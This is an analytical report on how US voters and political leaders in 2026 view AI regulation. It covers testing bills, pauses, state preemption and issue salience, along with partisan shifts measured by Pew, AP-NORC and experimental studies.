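**Testing.** Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post of majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Most Republicans on record prefer lighter regulation, but in July 2026 three of them joined three Democrats to introduce the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". Representative Jay Obernolte's office (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan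 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, describes the bill as a national framework for how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models. The three Republican sponsors are a small fraction of the more than 200 House Republicans, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. Voters of the two parties are much closer together than their legislators are.

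**Pauses and bans.** In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asks both candidates for leader to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning AI that improves itself beyond human control. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a pause, while Trump opposes even slowing down. No vote shows how many Democrats would follow Sanders, but the reaction of the dozen who disliked being labelled critics suggests that many would hesitate. Trump voters split almost evenly on a pause in Politico's September poll, so they are less opposed than he is.

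Party leaders might be closer to one another than to the public on open models. Hickenlooper also asked in his letter how best to promote open-source innovation, and JD Vance praised open source in 2024, while the public leaned against opening powerful models in polls from 2023 and 2024. But two politicians are weak evidence of what party leaders in general think, and neither was speaking specifically about the most dangerous models.

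**Preemption.** The White House and House Republican leaders disagree with most Republican voters about blocking state AI rules without a federal replacement. Senate Republicans voted the way most of those voters prefer, though their reasons may have differed. Both parties are divided internally over a federal law that would replace state rules.

The claim that leaders are polarised and voters are united is therefore about half right. Republicans in Congress are far more favourable to AI than their voters, and state legislators divided over formal regulation even when they answered a survey in private. Differences in the questions put to leaders and voters can't fully explain these findings. They explain more of the contrast on testing, where voters judge a principle and members of Congress judge a bill with an agency, a budget and a clause about the states. State legislators also agreed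 on principles, but divided when asked in a survey who should enforce them.

In his letter, Hickenlooper presents AI safety as one of three priorities on which Democrats should show they can deliver, and he hopes to make them the party Americans trust on AI. Such a campaign could harden the positions of Republican leaders and perhaps their voters. Yet it can't succeed in the Senate on Democratic votes alone, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes and Hickenlooper expects the party to hold 56 seats at most. Van Hollen's plan starts with bills that already have sponsors in both parties, and Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

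## How firm public support is: knowledge, priority and party cues

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with plans for many AI bills, so party leaders may soon fight over measures that voters have so far judged only in polls. Support could then weaken if people know little about AI, care more about other issues, or adopt their party leaders' positions. Researchers have measured knowledge and priorities fairly well but have hardly tested how leaders' positions affect opinion on AI.

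### What people know, and what they do about it

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They asked how systems such as ChatGPT work and offered the chance of a small bonus for a correct answer. Only 24% correctly said that the models predict patterns. The other options were that the models follow an elaborate set of rules, or that they have developed a form of intelligence by replicating the human brain. Random guessing would have produced 33% correct answers, so many people seem to have a mistaken idea of how AI works rather than simply not knowing.

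People who know little about AI can still hold sensible views about policy. Most people who want safety tests for medicines couldn't explain how any drug works. Low knowledge matters more for measures that depend on a technical distinction, such as limits on open models, because a campaigner's description may be the first one a voter has heard.

In the study's control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample did.

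That drop overstates how insincere the answers were, because the polling company allowed a link to the petitions only on the survey's last screen, and respondents had to leave the survey and sign publicly. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the American signatures would number 6.8 million if scaled up to the whole population.

Support for promoting AI was the least firm. In the control group, about a quarter of those willing to sign a petition chose the one to promote AI, but it received only 12% of the actual signatures. The petition to protect workers received 36%, and the one combining both aims received 52%.

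### What a politician's statement changed

The petitions matched three short statements that Battiston and colleagues had written for an experiment. Each respondent read one statement, chosen at random, or none. The statements came from fictitious politicians with no party:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised policies to protect workers.
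- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, listed both sets of effects, and promised to promote the technology and protect workers.

The table compares people who read each statement with people who read none. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Change in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene, all three countries | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
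| Want politicians to intervene, United States | −5.7 | (+2.8) | +6.3 |
| Willing to sign a petition, all three countries | −3.0 | −3.5 | (+0.8) |
| Willing to sign a petition, United States | −5.1 | −5.1 | (+2.4) |

The statements moved opinion on intervention in the expected directions, but the optimistic and balanced ones made people less willing to sign anything. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest of the three to a call for regulation, didn't reduce willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude from the drop in willingness that politicizing AI lowers mobilization, which is too broad. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that hopeful or mixed messages make people less inclined to act.

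The researchers measured polarization by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one. Among those willing to sign, the balanced petition's share rose by about 4 points after the optimistic statement and 6 points after the balanced one. The statements also tended to weaken people's earlier beliefs. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic. If political messages move people towards the middle, a party gains little by campaigning on AI, and the researchers think this helps explain why parties have mostly avoided the issue.

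But the study doesn't test party cues, which are signals from party leaders about where their party stands on an issue. Respondents heard one politician, didn't know their party, and heard no reply from an opponent. In a real fight over a licensing bill, a Republican would hear that Democrats wanted it and Trump did not. The statements were also about jobs, not testing or pausing advanced models.

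The effects didn't last, either. When 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey about two months later, demand for intervention no longer differed between the groups. One speech by a stranger therefore has little lasting influence, but this may not hold for party leaders, who repeat their messages for years.

### How AI ranks among other issues

Few voters name AI as their main concern. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called it the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% ranked it second, while 29% put the cost of living first. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts, 1% chose AI as the top priority for Congress.

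Results are very different when a question asks only about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters consider it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

Both kinds of result can be accurate. Someone whose third-biggest worry is AI won't mention it when voters may choose only one or two issues, but can still call it important when asked to rate AI by itself. Respondents can also rate AI as important without giving up anything else. The 81% includes people who care about jobs but not about regulation. In Echelon's list, a person afraid of losing work to AI could have chosen "jobs and the economy", which 10% put first.

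Legislators respond to how highly voters rank an issue as well as to how many voters support a measure. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). A member of Congress who shares that view has little to fear from ignoring a testing bill, even if 70% of voters support it.

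All of these surveys came before the warnings of September 2026, which made AI more prominent. The November results suggest that AI still wasn't most voters' main concern. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error is a small problem.

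Data centers had more influence than those figures suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centers a major factor. Most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one built nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

For those Republicans, party outweighed disagreement over data centers. The exit polls can't show how many other voters changed their vote over the issue, since many opponents of data centers would have voted for Democrats anyway. Data centers also affect local electricity bills and land, so a voter who is angry about one may be less ready to punish a senator over rules for testing models.

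### Which party people trust on AI

Two polls in September 2026 seem to disagree about whether either party has an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published two days before AP-NORC began interviewing, describes a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. Its public summary doesn't give the percentages or the answer options.

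The question wording could explain the difference. AP-NORC let people reject both parties, and 39% did, more than chose either one. A question that required them to pick a party could easily produce a larger Democratic lead. For instance, if they split 60 to 40 for the Democrats, the lead would grow from 2 points to about 10.

They might well lean that way. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Some of them would presumably choose the Democrats because they dislike Trump's approach, even without much faith in the Democrats. Also, Rasmussen surveyed likely voters while AP-NORC surveyed all adults, so the balance between the parties could differ even with identical questions.

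A claim that Democrats "own" the issue therefore needs to include the full survey question. AP-NORC's result suggests that most people do not firmly associate AI with one party, and that either party could still win trust on it.

### How the party in the White House changes the answers

Pew Research Center has asked the same question about AI in daily life since 2021. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions.

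| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in 2023, but 1 point less likely in 2025. Trump replaced Biden as president in between, and the change of party in power may have made some Republicans less worried about AI and some Democrats more worried.

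Age is another possible explanation, but it accounts for little of the change. Younger adults lean Democratic, and McClain and Park (2026) show in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 47% between 2023 and 2025, while it fell by 5 to 7 points among people over 50. If a quarter of Democrats and an eighth of Republicans were under 30, and 40% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were over 50, these changes would explain only about 1.5 of the 14 points by which the gap between the parties moved.

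*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reports on a survey that has recruited 11 Americans a day since April 2024 and asks how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats on average since December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. Jones suggests that people's support for a powerful technology may depend on how much power their party has in Washington.

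The pattern fits that idea, but the exact month is uncertain because the sample is only eleven people a day from an opt-in panel, or about 330 a month, split between two parties and independents. The statement is also about developing AI, so responses to it don't measure support for regulating AI.

Trust in the government has changed even more than concern. Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Answers to a different question, which Pew asked in both 2024 and February 2026, indicate that the parties had switched places. The figures below are from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

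| Little or no confidence in | Republicans 2024 | Democrats 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans had been 16 points more distrustful of the government than Democrats, but two years later Democrats were 13 points more distrustful, a shift of 29 points. Even then, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government, which their own party led. A year earlier, 54% of them had expressed trust, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the earlier question asked about "the U.S." rather than "the U.S. government" and had different answer options.

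The Maryland surveys of 2024 and 2025 suggested that when people are asked about "government regulation", they think of whichever president is in office. A pollster who repeats the question after a change of president is therefore asking about a partly different proposal.

People can distrust the government to regulate AI and still want more rules. In two surveys that overlapped in February 2026, 74% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 77% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. If the two samples were alike, at least half of Democrats held both views. These Democrats may want Congress to write firm rules that leave the administration as little discretion as possible.

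If so, who is president should affect support for licensing more than support for liability, because a licensing agency's leaders would decide which models to allow, whereas courts would apply a liability law under any president. No poll has tested this.

### Experiments with leaders' names

An experiment could test party cues directly by giving everyone the same AI proposal and randomly attributing it to Trump, to leading Democrats or to nobody. A search found no published results from such an experiment. Some polls named the White House in questions about testing, or named supporters and critics of California's bill, but they gave every respondent the names, so they can't isolate the names' effect.

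The Rainey Center, a policy research group, asked voters about a pledge that it attributed to Trump. The pledge would require technology companies that build data centers to generate their own electricity, so that residents' bills would not rise. Overall, 56% supported it and 14% opposed it. Support was 65% among Republicans and 46% among Democrats. Trump's name may have created that 19-point gap, but the survey had no version without his name to test this. More than 90% of Democrats disapprove of Trump's performance, so many Democrats supported the pledge despite disapproving of him.

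Two studies are more closely related to AI, but neither tests a party cue about policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told people that Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, then measured support for an immediate halt to powerful AI. It tests reactions to a party's misconduct, not to its position on regulation. The registered study *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, asked participants to think about their own identity before dividing $100 among four organisations. It has no published results yet.

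Experiments on other subjects show that party cues can strongly affect support. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary US trade agreement. Support fell significantly among people who learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. If the same holds for AI, a Democratic bill on AI testing could lose support among Republican voters simply because Democrats proposed it.

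Voters may resist a party cue if they suspect the motive behind it. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) reports three experiments in which a party's endorsement influenced its supporters much less when they also learned that lobbyists or donors were behind the party's position. AI companies have lobbied heavily and openly against state rules, so Republicans may give Trump's position less weight if they connect it with that lobbying. Democratic cues could weaken in the same way if opponents persuade voters that wealthy donors are behind the push for regulation.

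### Republicans before and after September 2026

Trump sent a clear cue in September. On the 13th, after industry leaders had called for a slowdown, he said the warnings about AI were exaggerated (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A week later, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump was calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax.

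A search found no pollster that had put the same question to Republicans shortly before and shortly after these remarks. Comparisons between different pollsters point in opposite directions:

- In late May, 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 54% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast.
- When the Annenberg researchers repeated their survey in June and July, 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, 68% told the University of Southern California that it was doing too little.

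The fall on pace fits a cue from Trump, especially as the Democratic figure rose 5 points over the same period. But opinion on regulation moved the other way, and different wording or panels could explain either change. There is no sign that Republican support for regulation collapsed after Trump spoke.

Many Republicans may not have noticed what Trump said. *Trump and AI*, the survey of likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked what they thought he prioritised. Only 42% of Republicans answered innovation, while 28% answered safety and 30% weren't sure. Although 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure.

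That poll is weak evidence that Republican support for safety would survive a long campaign by Trump against AI rules, because a cue can't influence people who haven't heard it. But some Republicans knowingly disagreed with him. Since 73% put safety first, at least 15% of Republicans must have done so while believing that Trump puts innovation first.

Republican voters also heard disagreement with Trump from their own side. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that Republican candidates often disagreed with the president. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, lists Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders among the opponents of AI. A Republican voter could therefore follow a prominent Republican to either position.

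### Two forecasts

Some observers expect agreement on AI to last. Their case is strongest if Republican politicians keep disagreeing with one another, because voters then have no single party position to adopt. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026. Candidates in both parties went from mostly positive to significantly negative about data centers, and Republicans were more negative.

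Republican candidates may also have electoral reasons to distance themselves from the AI industry. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies, though the survey probably exaggerates the effect on actual votes, as do the institute's findings on preemption. Respondents also agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen.

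The rival forecast is that AI will follow the path of climate change. Democratic and Republican voters held fairly similar views on climate change around 1990, then moved far apart over the following decades as party leaders took opposing positions. The parties' equal concern about AI in 2025 could have been the point at which Democrats' concern overtook Republicans'. Later surveys support that reading, since Democrats were more worried than Republicans in 2026.

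Other evidence suggests that voters are starting to divide by party over AI. In Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, and the article suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring some Republicans. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's beliefs about AI and jobs, and the policies they wanted, already matched their political preferences. But a match at one time doesn't show that the division is growing. Policies on jobs also touch on old disputes about welfare and markets that a safety-testing requirement might avoid.

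Data centers are the closest thing to a test of the two forecasts, because Trump has defended them in public. Opinion was already split by party. In a July 2026 Politico poll, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, and opposition had grown faster among Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. If Republicans were taking their cue from Trump, their opposition should then have fallen. But Stan puts Republican opposition at 47% in September, and most Republicans in the November exit polls were opposed. The questions differ, and Trump voters and Republicans are not quite the same group, but these figures don't suggest that Trump won his party over.

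How much a cue from Trump would matter for an AI measure depends on how many Republicans already support it. The 12-point difference between the May and September polls on pace gives a rough idea of what a successful cue might do. In the repeat Annenberg survey of June and July, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, so a 12-point fall would end that majority. Required security testing had the support of 71% of Republicans in ARI's poll and would still have 59% after a fall of the same size.
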